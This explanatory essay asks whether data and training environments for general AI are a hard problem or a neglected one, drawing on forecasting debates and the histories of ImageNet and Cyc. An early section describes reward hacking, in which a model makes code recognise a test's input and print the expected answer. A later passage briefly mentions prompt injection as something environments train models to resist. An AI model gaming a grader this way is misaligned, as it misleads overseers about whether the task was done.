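# Is Training Data for General AI a Hard Problem or a Neglected One?

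## What data and training environments are, and how the dispute began

Current AI models are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a very large number of adjustable values called parameters. Developers produce this behaviour through training rather than writing it by hand. The training procedure gives the network something to predict or attempt, scores the result, and shifts the parameters slightly towards values that would have scored better. The trained model's behaviour depends on the learning method, the computing power used, and the material the network learns from.

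People who forecast general AI (a system that can do most of the intellectual work people do) have mostly studied the first two. Since about 2020, some of them have argued over data and training environments. One camp holds that nobody knows which data or environments would produce general AI, and that this is a deep problem. The other holds that hardly anyone had tried very hard to build them.

### Datasets, environments, tasks and graders

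A dataset is a stored collection of examples. A training objective is the number that training pushes down or up. In pretraining, the first and broadest stage of training a language model, the dataset is text and the objective is next-word prediction (strictly, models predict fragments of words). The model takes the start of a passage and assigns a probability to every word that could come next. If it gives the word that actually comes next probability p, the loss is −log p. Suppose the passage runs "The capital of France is" and the next word is "Paris". The loss is 0.22 if the model gave "Paris" a probability of 0.8, and 2.30 if it gave it 0.1. Training lowers the average loss over the whole dataset. Researchers often report this average as perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the average loss. A perplexity of 10 means the model's uncertainty was about the same as in a choice among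 ten equally likely words.

Training a model to predict the next word requires no human labels, because the next word is already in the text. Nobody has to decide in advance which skills the model should acquire, either. Learning anything that helps predict the next word, from spelling to chemistry, lowers the loss, provided the text contains enough of it to learn from. That condition concerns coverage, which is the range of skills and knowledge that the data contains at all, as distinct from its amount or quality.

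An environment is the setting in which a model acts during training, including the actions it can take and the rules that determine their results. A task is a goal within an environment, and it comes with a grader, which is the test, program or model that scores an attempt. For example, an environment might be a copy of a code repository (the folder that holds a software project's files) on an isolated machine, where the model can open files, edit them and run commands. Suppose the program crashes on 29 February, and a programmer has written a test that fails because of this bug. The task is to fix the program so that the test passes. The grader runs this test and all the tests that passed before, and returns 1 if they all pass and 0 if any fails.

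In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task like this many times, and training adjusts it towards the attempts that scored well. If 3 of 16 attempts pass, the model becomes a little more likely to do what it did in those 3. The model produces its own data by attempting tasks, so more computing power means more data, as long as there are tasks worth attempting. The score in this example is a verifiable reward, meaning that a machine can compute it reliably. But a model could still pass by making the program recognise the test's input and print the expected answer. This would be reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing what the task was meant to require.

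Somebody has to write each such task, or a program that generates them, and supply a grader that is hard to fool. People wrote the text on the web, by contrast, for reasons unrelated to training models. Many people in the field loosely call each task with its grader an "environment", so a repository with 500 failing tests counts as 500 environments. Raw counts therefore mean little, especially since a developer can generate endless primary-school arithmetic problems that teach a strong model nothing new.

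### How the biological anchors report treated data

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, circulated a draft report forecasting transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Cotra asked when somebody could afford the computation needed to train it, and used biology to estimate how much that would be. Some of these "biological anchors" use the processing in a human brain to guess the size of a comparable model, then multiply by the number of examples a model of that size would need. Another, which served mainly as an upper bound, is the amount of computation evolution performed to produce humans. Cotra then projected hardware prices, spending and algorithmic progress to estimate the probability, for each year, that some project could afford enough computation. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological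 Anchors*, an essay about the report, the forecast gave transformative AI a 10% chance of arriving by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

This calculation includes the number of training examples, because more examples take more computation, but not what they would have to be examples of. Cotra addressed that omission in a caveat, saying that to be precise, one should adjust the probability "downward by some amount" in case datasets and environments were not ready by the time the computation was.

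Cotra treated datasets as infrastructure that takes time to build. She expected the model to give too high a probability for the very near term, such as 2025, because a few years is little time to assemble datasets, test robustness and comply with regulations. For 2075 she expected it to give too low a probability, because by then somebody would probably have found a different route. Holden Karnofsky, one of the heads of Open Philanthropy, quoted her reasoning in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (2021), where he defended the report.

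### Easy paths and hard paths

The AI researcher Richard Ngo had taken the opposite approach that July and started with the environment. In *Environments as a bottleneck in AGI development*, Ngo (2020) asked how readily a given environment would lead training to artificial general intelligence (AGI). Every possible setting of a network's parameters can be pictured as a point on a map, with the loss as the height of the ground, so that training moves the network downhill. The answer then depends partly on how low the generally intelligent systems lie compared with all the others, which reflects how strongly the environment rewards generality. It also depends on whether the slopes lead to those systems. A network may instead settle in a nearby hollow, where it has a narrow skill and every small change makes it worse.

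According to the easy paths hypothesis, many environments let networks improve gradually until they reach general intelligence, and reward it heavily once it appears. According to the hard paths hypothesis, such environments are rare, even among large collections of varied tasks, and an environment would need special features to keep networks from getting stuck in local optima. Ngo listed some features that people had proposed, including competition between many agents, realistic simulation and particular kinds of human feedback.

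Ngo's main argument for hard paths came from the history of the field. Researchers had expected chess, then Go, then the strategy video game StarCraft to require general intelligence, but programs mastered each game and could do nothing else. The training score measures only performance on the task at hand, so there is no principled way to reward transfer, which is improvement on tasks outside the training. Developers can add more tasks, but never close to the full variety that a general system would face. They can also use regularisation, techniques that discourage a network from memorising its training examples, but nobody knew how much that would help to produce the kind of generality that lets people do mathematics without having evolved for it.

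The fact that humans became intelligent without anyone designing their environment did not reassure Ngo, because observers can only find themselves in a world where this happened. Developers, unlike evolution, can design environments deliberately, but this did not reassure Ngo either. They can give a model human language ready-made, which saves a great deal of work, but other useful features looked harder to supply. Even the best video games of the time didn't allow flexible tool use, and a model meant to invent scientific theories might need thousands or millions of example theories to learn from. Above all, Ngo wrote, nobody knew which features would matter, and anyone with a list of the right tasks should ask why earlier researchers' lists had been wrong.

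Three games are a small sample, and an unusual one, since an environment like Go contains nothing beyond the game itself. OpenAI's GPT-3, which came out seven weeks before Ngo's post, was the obvious counterexample. It was a language model that had only learned to predict text, yet it could translate, answer questions and pick up new tasks from a few examples in its prompt. Rohin Shah, who edited the *Alignment Newsletter*, commented that hard paths had been a central reason why he expected general AI later than others who worked on deep learning. GPT-3 had made him more inclined to think that "designing the environment won't be too hard", so he now expected general AI sooner than he had before. Ngo agreed that GPT-3 was evidence that the environment mattered less than he had thought. He still doubted that it could reason, and thought that progress from training on language alone might well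 level off before a successor could.

The writer gwern, who had argued early on that larger networks would keep getting better, objected in the comments that a shortage of environments was plainly not what held the field back. Nobody had failed at Go because they lacked a good simulator of the rules. Researchers commonly tested game-playing systems on a set of 57 Atari games, and a 58th would not have helped with the ones they could not yet solve. Collecting the text had not been the hard part of GPT-3, and OpenAI had not even used all of it once. Few people in reinforcement learning would say that their biggest obstacle was having already solved every environment.

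Ngo answered that slow progress within existing environments was weak evidence, since the issue was whether different ones would bring general AI closer. He granted that environments were a less convincing bottleneck in 2020 than over the coming decades. But he asked whether people would know what to do with 10,000 times as much computing power and ten more years of progress in algorithms. If not, environments would become the constraint unless somebody worked on them in the meantime. This seems a fair reply, because a shortage that doesn't limit progress now can still limit it later. But it also changes the claim from one that could be checked in 2020 to a prediction.

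Steven Byrnes, a researcher who studies brain-like AI, argued that GPT-3 was held back by "the wrong architecture, not the wrong environment". In his view, GPT-3 had shown that an environment full of human language was already enough to bring out a wide array of human-like concepts. An architecture is the design of the network, which for GPT-3 is the transformer. Transformers learn more from a given text than the recurrent networks that came before them, and later recurrent networks learn more than the simple early ones. Byrnes asked why this progress should stop at the transformer, and he expected that some future method, with the same text and the same objective, would produce general AI where GPT-3 had not.

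Ngo and Shah both took the other side. They thought of reasoning as a property of the trained model that develops if the training task requires it. So if a powerful network learns to predict text and still cannot reason, then predicting text does not require reasoning, and a new architecture trained on the same task would not reason either. Shah added that nobody yet knew whether a larger transformer would fail in this way. Ngo saw GPT-3's fluency, like the chess computer Deep Blue, as evidence that a task needed less general intelligence than people had thought, though GPT-3's fluency was much weaker evidence. Byrnes and Ngo could therefore explain the same failure of the same model differently, and they could not tell from the failure alone who was right.

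### The exchange of 2021–22

Cotra's caveat about datasets came up again at the end of 2021, when Karnofsky answered Eliezer Yudkowsky's long attack on biological forecasts. Yudkowsky has written about the dangers of AI since the early 2000s. Karnofsky argued, in part, that enough computing power for a brute-force method, together with "decades more time to produce new innovations and environments", gave a soft upper bound on how long transformative AI would take.

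In the comments, greghb, who had worked on benchmarks for language models, called the caveat the weakest part of the report. He argued that developers had been lucky with GPT-3 because next-word prediction could draw on a vast stock of existing writing, which gave them an obvious use for more computing power. If the signal in plain text proved too weak, they would be stuck. A forecast would then have to estimate what data general AI requires, and greghb was not sure anyone knew. The only upper bound he could suggest was "the complete history of earth since life emerged".

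Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster of AI progress, disagreed. He replied that money can usually buy data, and that a company spending billions on computing can afford to hire people to produce some. He added that most people whose judgement he trusted saw computing power as the main constraint, and that humans do not need much data. Nor would money have to buy data for every task, because data for one transformative or dangerous task would be enough. Kokotajlo also thought that Cotra had already allowed for the risk. She had given a 10% chance that no amount of computation, not even 10^70 operations, would be enough with the ideas of 2020. He compared 10^70 operations to running evolution a billion times. He interpreted about half of that 10% as the chance of a severe shortage of data or environments, and said that anyone who preferred 25% could enter that figure in Cotra's spreadsheet.

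greghb wanted forecasters to acknowledge that the problem of datasets and environments was "hard and unsolved" and as important as computing power, and then to analyse what solving it would take. He was not asking for a number in a spreadsheet. He thought Kokotajlo's impression that money buys data came from selection bias. Money does buy parallel texts for translation or video with captions, he argued, but those cases are familiar because they were easy. Transformative tasks are hard, and data that contains the structure needed to learn them is also hard to make. He did not claim that research could never produce such data, but he thought a forecast could not leave the problem to a footnote.

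Kokotajlo had also asked what progress on data had looked like over the past ten years. In language processing, greghb answered, there had been basically none. Researchers had plain text, parallel texts and labelled sets for jobs such as question answering, much as before. Worse, they could not measure the thing they wanted. Many of them thought that the benchmarks of the day bore little relation to any real task, and nobody could put a number on how close GPT-3 was to a general understanding of language. Without a measure there is no loss to compute, and without a loss there is nothing to train on. (He told readers to discount his view somewhat, since his own work had made him feel how hard the problem was.)

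Money bought the datasets people know about, but because of selection bias, that doesn't show it will buy the rest. Selection bias isn't evidence that the rest are hard to make, though. The record would look the same if they were merely expensive, dull to make, or useless until models improved.

Kokotajlo's next comment addressed this gap. He wrote that all anyone knew was that the problem had been "too hard for the amount of effort that's been expended so far", and that it might not be much harder than that. He agreed that the biological anchors model would be better with an explicit treatment of data, and ranked that fairly high among the extensions he would like to see. He also asked whether greghb expected no progress on data in the next ten years if the last ten had brought none, and whether greghb therefore forecast general AI in something like fifty years.

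greghb had not worked out how a data bottleneck should change the forecast, but said he might expect a longer wait if the lack of progress was "not for lack of trying". He answered at greater length Kokotajlo's question about what was wrong with perplexity as a measure. The essay Kokotajlo had cited in its favour relied on two small experiments, with 8 and 24 data points. Both compared perplexity with people's impressions of how human a model's output sounded, which greghb considered vague and easy to game. Low perplexity did show that a model had picked up grammar, but whether the text held enough signal to learn something like physics was a separate question, and he doubted that anyone could tell if a model was learning it.

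In summing up his case, greghb wrote that researchers had put "very little effort" into finding out whether their datasets contained adequate signal, in part because they were not sure how to evaluate the skills in question. Kokotajlo agreed that the effort had been small, but he took this as a reason to expect quick gains once people tried. To greghb, the difficulty of evaluation partly explained the small effort, since people seldom put years into a goal when they cannot tell whether they are getting nearer.

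He also argued against the idea that data for a single task would be enough. Computer scientists call a problem "complete" for a class if every other problem in the class can be turned into it, so that a method for solving it solves them all. Hard intellectual tasks might be related in this way. Question answering, for example, includes translation, because one can ask how to say a given passage in French. A long list of transformative tasks would then offer far fewer separate chances of success than its length suggests. He acknowledged that this argument was far from tight, and the example shows the relation in only one direction, since a system that translates well may be unable to answer questions. He also agreed that good data could be had for translation. If the tasks really were equivalent, good data for any one of them would make the others solvable too, so the argument supports Kokotajlo's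 position as much as it weakens it.

Karnofsky joined late and sided with greghb on most of the specifics. He, too, was unconvinced that one task would be enough. He wrote that people who claim there are five or more independent tasks whose automation would transform the world have to explain why transformative events have been so rare in history. He did not expect a freshly initialised network to match human sample efficiency, meaning the ability to learn a skill from as little data as a person needs. He thought developers would first have to train it at length to reach that ability, although he noted that some AI scientists disagreed. He found it plausible that datasets and environments would be a major blocker, and rated greghb's objection above the points Yudkowsky had concentrated on.

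He still sympathized with Cotra's numbers, and said he had held all these opinions while she was drafting the report. Computing power was still an important constraint, and funding was rising. If computing became plentiful and data became the obstacle, he expected efforts "to become heavily focused there", and several decades is a long time. He also listed possible sources of data. The internet was growing, and AI could help find and clean what was on it. Companies could record researchers and contractors at work, or design products that collect data. Science and engineering looked especially suitable, since so much of the work already leaves digital records. Or developers could let AI systems compete with one another under something like natural selection, on the theory that most of the challenge in the human environment comes from other people. That would take a lot of computing power but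 might not require anyone to get the details of the surroundings right.

Karnofsky made two predictions here, and only the first is safe. He predicted that money and talent would go where the obstacle is, which seems likely enough in an industry with so much of both. He also predicted that they would succeed, provided there was a "not-prohibitively-difficult way to do this". He thought there probably was one, but Greghb had complained that nobody knew.

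### The three views at their strongest

The difficulty view is the claim that getting suitable data and environments for general AI is a deep problem that money and labour alone will not solve. Its best argument is that nobody can specify data that would teach general understanding or scientific originality, or check it on delivery, the way a company can with an order for a thousand translated books. More spending would then go to whatever people can already specify and measure, and would produce systems that excel at those things, as happened with chess and Go. Ngo's hard paths hypothesis supports this view but is a different claim, because suitable environments could be rare and still be easy to build for someone who knew which features mattered. On the difficulty view, nobody knows which features matter, and no routine procedure will identify them.

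The effort view is the claim that enough money and labour can produce suitable data and environments by known means. Its defenders can accept that data was not easy to get. They attribute the thin record on environments to companies sensibly spending on computing power instead, as long as larger networks trained on more text kept improving. They also argue that developers can build tasks for one kind of work after another, relying partly on transfer between them, without having to specify general intelligence. If the first systems speed up AI research, later tasks will become cheaper to build. More recently, some have argued that reinforcement learning has so far used poor environments, because good ones were hard to obtain quickly, and that progress will jump when good ones arrive. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up*, mostly dismissed the jump and expected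 progress to stay roughly on its existing course. That forecast is compatible with the effort view, since steady progress may already depend on environments that keep getting better.

On the learning-method view, the shortfall is in how AI systems learn, and better methods would make existing data enough. Byrnes held a version of this view in 2020. Another commenter under Karnofsky's post came close to it. He complained that Cotra's method extrapolated from GPT-3, and said a better forecast would track how fast AI's data efficiency was approaching the brain's. Two facts support the view. People become generally intelligent on a small fraction of the text that a language model reads, and transformers got more out of the same text than earlier networks did. If the view is right, both of the other camps have misidentified the problem. Present systems may well need data that is hard to specify,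 and money may well buy a good deal of it, but they need it because they learn inefficiently, and better methods would reduce that need.

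## What evidence would separate a hard problem from a neglected one

Both sides of the 2021 exchange agreed that researchers had put little effort into data and had made little progress. A small calculation shows how weakly these facts favour either view. Start at even odds, with a 50% chance that data is a hard problem in the sense of the difficulty view and a 50% chance that it is merely neglected. Suppose that a decade of low effort brings no progress with probability 0.95 if the problem is hard and 0.80 if it is neglected. (All the probabilities here are invented to show the structure.) The second figure is nearly as high as the first because a handful of people usually fail at a neglected problem too. After such a decade, the probability of "hard" is

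0.5 × 0.95 / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.80) = 0.54.

Ten years without progress raise the probability that the problem is hard by only four percentage points, from 50% to 54%. Suppose developers then make a heavy effort, which has a 0.80 probability of failing if the problem is hard and 0.10 if it is neglected. If the effort fails, the probability of "hard" rises to 90%. Without the decade of no progress, the same failure would have raised it from 50% to 89%, so the decade adds almost nothing. If the effort succeeds, the probability of "hard" falls from 54% to 21%.

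Owen Cotton-Barratt came to a similar conclusion in *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*, an essay for the Global Priorities Project, without dividing problems into two kinds. In his model, a problem is solved once total spending reaches a threshold, and spending less achieves nothing. Someone who doesn't know the threshold even to within a factor of ten can spread their belief evenly over a logarithmic scale. If x is the lowest plausible threshold and y the highest, the chance of success by the time spending reaches z is log(z/x) / log(y/x), so each doubling of total spending is equally likely to be the one that solves the problem. Failure after spending z shows only that the threshold is above z.

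For example, suppose the cost of solving the problem is between $1 million and $1 trillion, with each factor of ten equally likely, and the problem counts as hard if the cost is above $10 billion. The probability that it is hard is then two in six, or 33%. Spending $10 million without success raises this to 40%, and spending $1 billion without success raises it to 67%.

Cotton-Barratt meant the model for one-off questions, such as how to build an economical fusion reactor. He contrasted these with giving every child a laptop, which is also hard, but people can estimate its cost fairly well because it repeats a known task. The effort view treats training data as a similar kind of problem to the laptops. The model also assumes that a solution exists, and Cotton-Barratt told a commenter to handle doubts about that with a separate probability. The difficulty view amounts to assigning a substantial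 probability to there being no solution.

AI companies have now begun to put heavy effort into data. Their spending on outside data has risen to billions of dollars a year, according to *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, an article in the AI news publication Transformer. Companies can be short of data in several ways, so the effort will not succeed or fail as a whole.

### Quantity, quality and coverage

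Tom Davidson, a senior research fellow at the research organisation Forethought, distinguished three kinds of data shortage in *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), crediting the breakdown to Herbie Bradley. If quantity is short, developers need more of what they already have, such as more coding tasks of the same difficulty. If quality is short, they have data on the right skills but need better examples, such as expert step-by-step solutions to difficult mathematics problems. If coverage is short, they have no data on the skill. For instance, a developer may have thousands of finished financial models in Excel but no record of anyone building one.

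Quantity is the easiest problem to fix with money, because a buyer can show a supplier a sample and check the delivery against it. But no company can pay people to write another web's worth of text, and Davidson thinks that limits on quantity and quality already reduce the gains from larger pretraining runs. Money also improves quality, up to what he calls the human-quality ceiling, roughly the best data that developers can easily get from experts or from things experts have made. Beyond that, someone has to create better examples than any that exist. Experts can still write tasks that they couldn't solve but whose answers they can check, so Davidson expects progress to continue above the ceiling, but more slowly.

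Whether a gap in coverage is a hard problem or a neglected one depends on why the data is missing. If people have the skill but nobody has recorded it, recording them is a straightforward remedy. Davidson proposes that 1,000 people in each job record their screens and wear head cameras, which would yield about 300 years of experience in four months. He is less sure that their employers would agree, since many companies rely on such data to keep competitors out.

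Other data doesn't exist at all. Tom Reed, a former researcher at the AI policy centre GovAI, told Transformer that this is true of much of what a model would need to master AI research. Some of it is knowledge that people have never put into words, and some depends on studies that nobody has run. The view that training data is a hard problem is most plausible here, especially where nobody knows which skill is missing.

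### Five tests

In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a published conversation with Ajeya Cotra, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argued that single yes-or-no forecasts are too narrow to decide between broad views of AI. He preferred to collect many indicators and judge which view fits them best. The table lists five indicators for the dispute over data, with the result that would favour each view.

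| Test | Difficulty view | Effort view | Learning-method view |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Does capability keep rising as spending on data rises? | Gains level off, or each one costs far more than the last | Gains continue at a price developers can bear | A new training method brings large gains from the same data |
| 2. Can builders specify in advance which data would suffice? | No, and one list of tasks after another proves wrong | Yes, and data made to the specification produces the skill | The choice matters little, because a better learner can use ordinary material |
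| 3. Does training on some tasks transfer to others? | Very little, and nobody can list all the tasks to cover | Enough to keep the list of tasks affordable | Trained models transfer poorly, but one learning method picks up many new skills from a few examples each |
| 4. Can anyone measure whether a dataset contains the needed signal? | No, or only by training a full-sized model on it | Yes, small trial runs predict what a dataset will teach | A new method learns a skill from data that taught earlier models nothing |
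| 5. Can machines take over the production of data? | Only where people already have good data and graders | Yes, in new fields too, and the price of a task falls | Machines help mainly by inventing methods that need less data |

**Returns to spending.** The best-known public estimate covers only computing power, which is one part of what data costs. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Toby Ord used the results of OpenAI's reasoning models on a mathematics contest. Giving a model 100 times more computing power to answer raised its score from about 20% to about 80%, while using 100 times more in reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to about 66%. At that rate, reinforcement learning would need 10,000 times more computing power to match the gain from using 100 times more to answer.

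The research group Epoch AI replied in *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) that the evidence was thin, because OpenAI's chart had few data points and no numbers on one axis. The slope also depends on how developers train their models. In one study, a newer training recipe gained more than twice as much as a common one from the same proportional increase in computing power. Epoch AI thought that better and more varied tasks had probably also made the slope steeper.

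The recipe is evidence for the learning-method view and the tasks are evidence for the effort view, but outsiders see only their combined effect. Davidson finds it quite plausible that better data accounts for much of what forecasters have counted as progress in algorithms. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* proposes isolating the role of data. One way would be to train models with an old and a new method, each on old data and on new data, and compare the four results.

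A rising cost per gain is weak evidence that the problem is hard. In Cotton-Barratt's model, successes become more expensive even for problems that money will eventually solve, because each new chance of success requires another doubling of spending. Both sides can therefore accept Nathan Lambert's claim, in Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress*, that every further task is getting more expensive to solve. Costs also fall after the first success. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of running a model at a given level of capability falls by a factor of very roughly five to ten each year. Stronger evidence of difficulty would be flat performance in a field where spending on tasks had grown tenfold and the graders were sound.

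For a fair test, builders have to write down the dataset, the skill and the expected score before training starts, because once a model has succeeded, anybody can say that its data was obviously right. Ngo was asking for such a specification for general AI when he wondered what people would do with 10,000 times the computing power.

But the effort view doesn't depend on a complete list. Davidson points out that AI companies can watch their own models fail at AI research, then write tasks and demonstrations that target those failures. In that case, the relevant measure is whether the fixes accumulate, so that each round of failures takes less effort to fix than the last.

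A shortage of skilled people can also be mistaken for a failure to specify what is needed. Peter McIntyre runs Trajectory Labs, which builds environments for AI companies. Some of these environments train models to resist prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads. He told Transformer that this work requires top specialists in attacking AI systems, and that a limited number are available to hire. He said builders who go too fast will "just produce slop". His company knows what it needs, so this is evidence that supply is slow and expensive, which is compatible with the effort view.

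Cotra and Narayanan disagree about how fast AI will change the world, but they agreed that testing for transfer would help separate their views. Cotra asked whether training on games, code and simulations, where data is easy to collect, would carry over to messy tasks such as booking flights. Narayanan said that significant transfer would count against his thesis that the outside world sets a speed limit on AI. He added that the consequences of errors matter too. Mistakes that are tolerable when a model drafts a research report are not tolerable when it spends somebody's money, so a skill may transfer without being reliable enough to be useful.

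Outsiders can't measure transfer because they don't know what the model trained on. In Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), a podcast episode, Davidson and his colleague James Tillman discuss this obstacle and the case for making such data public. A company could run the test by leaving a whole family of tasks, such as accounting, out of training and checking whether the model improves at them anyway.

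Davidson notes that a network that has learned chess cannot play Go, but AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's learning program, mastered both. He thinks reinforcement learning on language models still generalises in a fairly limited way, and he expects learning methods to transfer much better than trained models do. If he is right, developers could still solve the problem with a better method even if every model they train transfers poorly.

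When greghb doubted that anyone could tell whether a model was learning physics from text, he observed that some of the text came from textbooks with exercises and answers at the back, so a model that learned to do the exercises would predict the answers better. Researchers could train small models on varying amounts of such text and check whether the drop in their loss on answers in unseen textbooks predicts how a large model will do. If such forecasts held up across many skills, builders could use small models to compare datasets before committing to a large training run.

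If any learner acquires the skill from a dataset, that shows the signal was there, but a failure could mean either that the signal is missing or that the learner cannot use it. This ambiguity divided Byrnes and Ngo over GPT-3. Forethought estimates that today's language models learn from 100,000 to a million times more text than a person ever processes. That doesn't show that the text alone is enough, because a person also learns by seeing, touching and acting on things.

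**Machine-made data.** Checking an answer is often easier than finding one, so developers can have a model generate many mathematics problems, keep those whose solutions check out, and train the next model on them. Sceptics told *Transformer* that this breaks down outside fields where answers are easy to check, because a model can't produce data that captures messy real-world settings until it understands them, and it needs that data to understand them.

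Davidson describes a related problem within AI research. Models know the transformer well because people have written millions of posts, tutorials and programs that use it. When an AI system invents an equally important technique, no such collection will exist, and a few write-ups will not replace it. The system would have to generate many varied examples, and at present synthetic data often teaches models less well than human data. Davidson thinks developers can manage the extra work. Such a technique would also allow a clean version of the test, which is whether a successor model can learn to use it from machine-made examples. Because no person would have written about the technique, the model could not be repackaging human data.

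### Two traps

Developers start in fields where training data is easy to get, so their early successes are weak evidence about harder fields. OpenAI trained o1, the model that began the current wave of reinforcement learning, on mathematics and programming problems with verifiable answers, and Epoch AI describes how companies widened the range from there. Suppose developers rank twenty fields by how easy the data looks and succeed in the first eight. Because these are the easiest eight, developers could have the same successes even if the ninth field were impossible. Laplace's rule of succession would give a 90% chance of success in the ninth, but only if the eight were a random sample. Better evidence would be whether costs and delays grew from the first field to the eighth, and how developers fared in fields they entered for other reasons, such as what customers would pay.

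Looking only at the problems that remain creates the opposite bias, because it makes AI seem to have made no progress. Cotra mentions a proposed milestone for general AI, the share of live issues on GitHub (a site where programmers keep their projects) that AI solves instead of people. Once AI can solve one type of issue, people will use it for all issues of that type, so the issues left for people will be the ones AI cannot solve.

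A problem can be both hard and neglected, and the other mistake is to overlook this, as in the calculation with even odds. Researchers may neglect a problem because it is hard, and a problem may have a known remedy that costs too much. Cotton-Barratt allows for this with a spike at the top of the range, which represents a slow, repetitive method that would certainly work. A cheaper method may or may not exist. Davidson's recording plan might be the slow method. Assuming a round $5,000 a month per person, recording 1,000 people for four months would cost $20 million in pay, and doing so for a thousand occupations would cost $20 billion. Reed expects that the first round of recording wouldn't work and that developers would need time to learn how to use it, and McIntyre thinks such recordings are probably too unstructured for current methods. The remedy could therefore cost several times as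 much and take years. Nobody can test the effort view until its defenders name a budget and a date, because "enough money" could otherwise mean any amount.

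## ImageNet, Cyc and OpenAI Universe: three earlier attempts to build the missing data

The effort view needs an estimate of the labour involved, and the image collection ImageNet started with one. Around 2007 the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and her student Jia Deng, then at Princeton, wanted labelled photographs of nearly every picturable thing that English has a noun for. They planned on 40,000 categories, with 10,000 candidate pictures each and three people checking every picture, and assumed a person could judge two pictures a second. That makes 1.2 billion judgements, or 600 million seconds. In *Where have we been?*, a talk on the project's history, Li and Deng (2017) put this at 19 years for one person working nonstop. At 2,000 working hours a year it comes to about 83 years of labour. That was far too much for a few undergraduates, but the job could be divided among any number of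 people.

### ImageNet

Most vision researchers of the time competed to build better models and tested them on small collections. Caltech101 held 9,000 images, and the PASCAL VOC benchmark about 30,000. Li's earlier work was on one-shot learning, in which a program learns a new category from one or a few examples, roughly as children do. With ImageNet she turned from the learning method to the data. She later recalled a mentor warning her that she had taken the idea too far and was leaping ahead of her field. The doubt was understandable, since programs still struggled with a hundred categories and researchers had little reason to collect thousands.

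Researchers had plenty of photographs, with more than 3 billion on Flickr alone, but they lacked reliable labels. *ImageNet* (Deng, Dong and colleagues, 2009) took its categories from WordNet, a database that sorts about 80,000 noun concepts from general to specific, so that "husky" comes under "working dog" and "dog". For each concept, the team queried several image search engines. The engines returned at most about a thousand pictures per query, so the team also searched for variants such as "whippet dog" and for translations into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. This produced over 10,000 candidates per concept, but only about one search result in ten matched the concept.

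Li and Deng describe three attempts at checking the pictures. The first used undergraduates, who were too slow. The second used programs to help with the labels, but a dataset made by machine "can only match the best algorithms of the time". The third used Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace where people do small online jobs for pay. Workers read a definition and marked the pictures that fitted it. Because some workers made mistakes or ignored the instructions, the team first had at least ten people vote on a sample from each category, and used the results to work out how far to trust a given set of votes. Two votes in favour and none against gave a 97% chance that a picture showed a cat, but only an 83% chance that it showed a Burmese cat, so the harder category got more votes per picture. Independent judges checked 80 categories and found that 99.7% of the pictures were correct.

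The 2009 version of ImageNet had 3.2 million images in 5,247 categories. By 2010, 49,000 workers from 167 countries had helped bring the total towards 15 million. This was well short of the 50 million Deng and colleagues had hoped for, but hundreds of times the size of PASCAL VOC.

From 2010 the team ran a yearly competition on a subset of about a million training images in 1,000 categories. A program could make five guesses per picture, and its error rate was the share of pictures for which all five were wrong. The best error rate was 28% in 2010 and about 26% in 2011. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto reached about 15% with a neural network later known as AlexNet, while the runner-up was at about 26%. Almost everybody then switched to neural networks, and by 2016 the error rate was down to 3%. The researcher Andrej Karpathy tried the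 task himself and got 5.1% wrong.

In 2010 and 2011, the data did little by itself. The early entrants mostly summarised each picture with features that researchers had designed by hand, and two years of work on the new dataset improved their results by two percentage points. Li and Deng list the return of neural networks among the project's "unexpected outcomes". But the network also needed the data. Convolutional networks, the type that won, had existed since the 1980s, and AlexNet, with its 60 million parameters, would mostly have memorised the 9,000 pictures of Caltech101. It also needed graphics chips, which were built for video games but suit the arithmetic of neural networks. Training took two of them five to six days, and on ordinary processors it would have taken so long that few people would have tried. Removing the data, the network or the chips would probably have lost most of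 the gain, so the credit can't sensibly be divided into percentages.

The data was the part somebody had to set out to make. Gamers had paid for the chips, and the network was an old design with improvements. This fits the effort view, and most of the tests from the previous section also support it. Li's group predicted that a large, clean and varied collection would bring breakthroughs in object recognition, and it did. The skill also transferred. Engineers could adapt a network trained on ImageNet to a new task with far fewer pictures, which worked so well that Irpan (2018), then a researcher at Google Brain, wrote that he would recommend it to anyone with an image classification problem. More data continued to help, but each further gain took more images than the last. Li and Deng quote a 2017 finding that performance on vision tasks rose by about the same amount with each tenfold increase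 in training images.

The specification was wrong in its details, though. Deng and colleagues had presented the hierarchy of concepts as a main attraction, but few researchers used it, and most trained on only about one million of the 15 million images. The project succeeded despite these mistakes because labels were cheap enough for the group to collect more than anyone needed. In early trials in 2009, the team matched new pictures of 16 kinds of animal to their nearest neighbours in ImageNet, and found that clean labels and full resolution improved recognition. These findings were encouraging, but no one could have foreseen the 2012 result from them.

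ImageNet was also an easy case in one important respect, because almost anybody can tell in half a second whether a picture contains a cat, without knowing how anyone else has labeled other pictures.

### Cyc

The computer scientist Doug Lenat had started building a much less divisible kind of data in 1984 with Cyc, an attempt to write down common sense. Lenat thought AI was caught in a circle, because a program must understand text to learn from it, but needs everyday knowledge to understand it. In "the box is in the pen", for example, "pen" must mean an enclosure, because boxes don't fit inside writing pens. Writers leave such knowledge out because their readers already have it. *CYC* (Lenat, 1995) gives examples of facts too obvious to print, such as that you have to be awake to eat, or that half a lump of peanut butter is a lump of peanut butter while half a table is not a table.

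Lenat's solution was to write roughly a million of these facts by hand. He expected that with that much knowledge, the program could begin to read and learn the rest for itself in the mid-1990s. He and his colleague Mary Shepherd thought they had little chance of success but saw no alternative.

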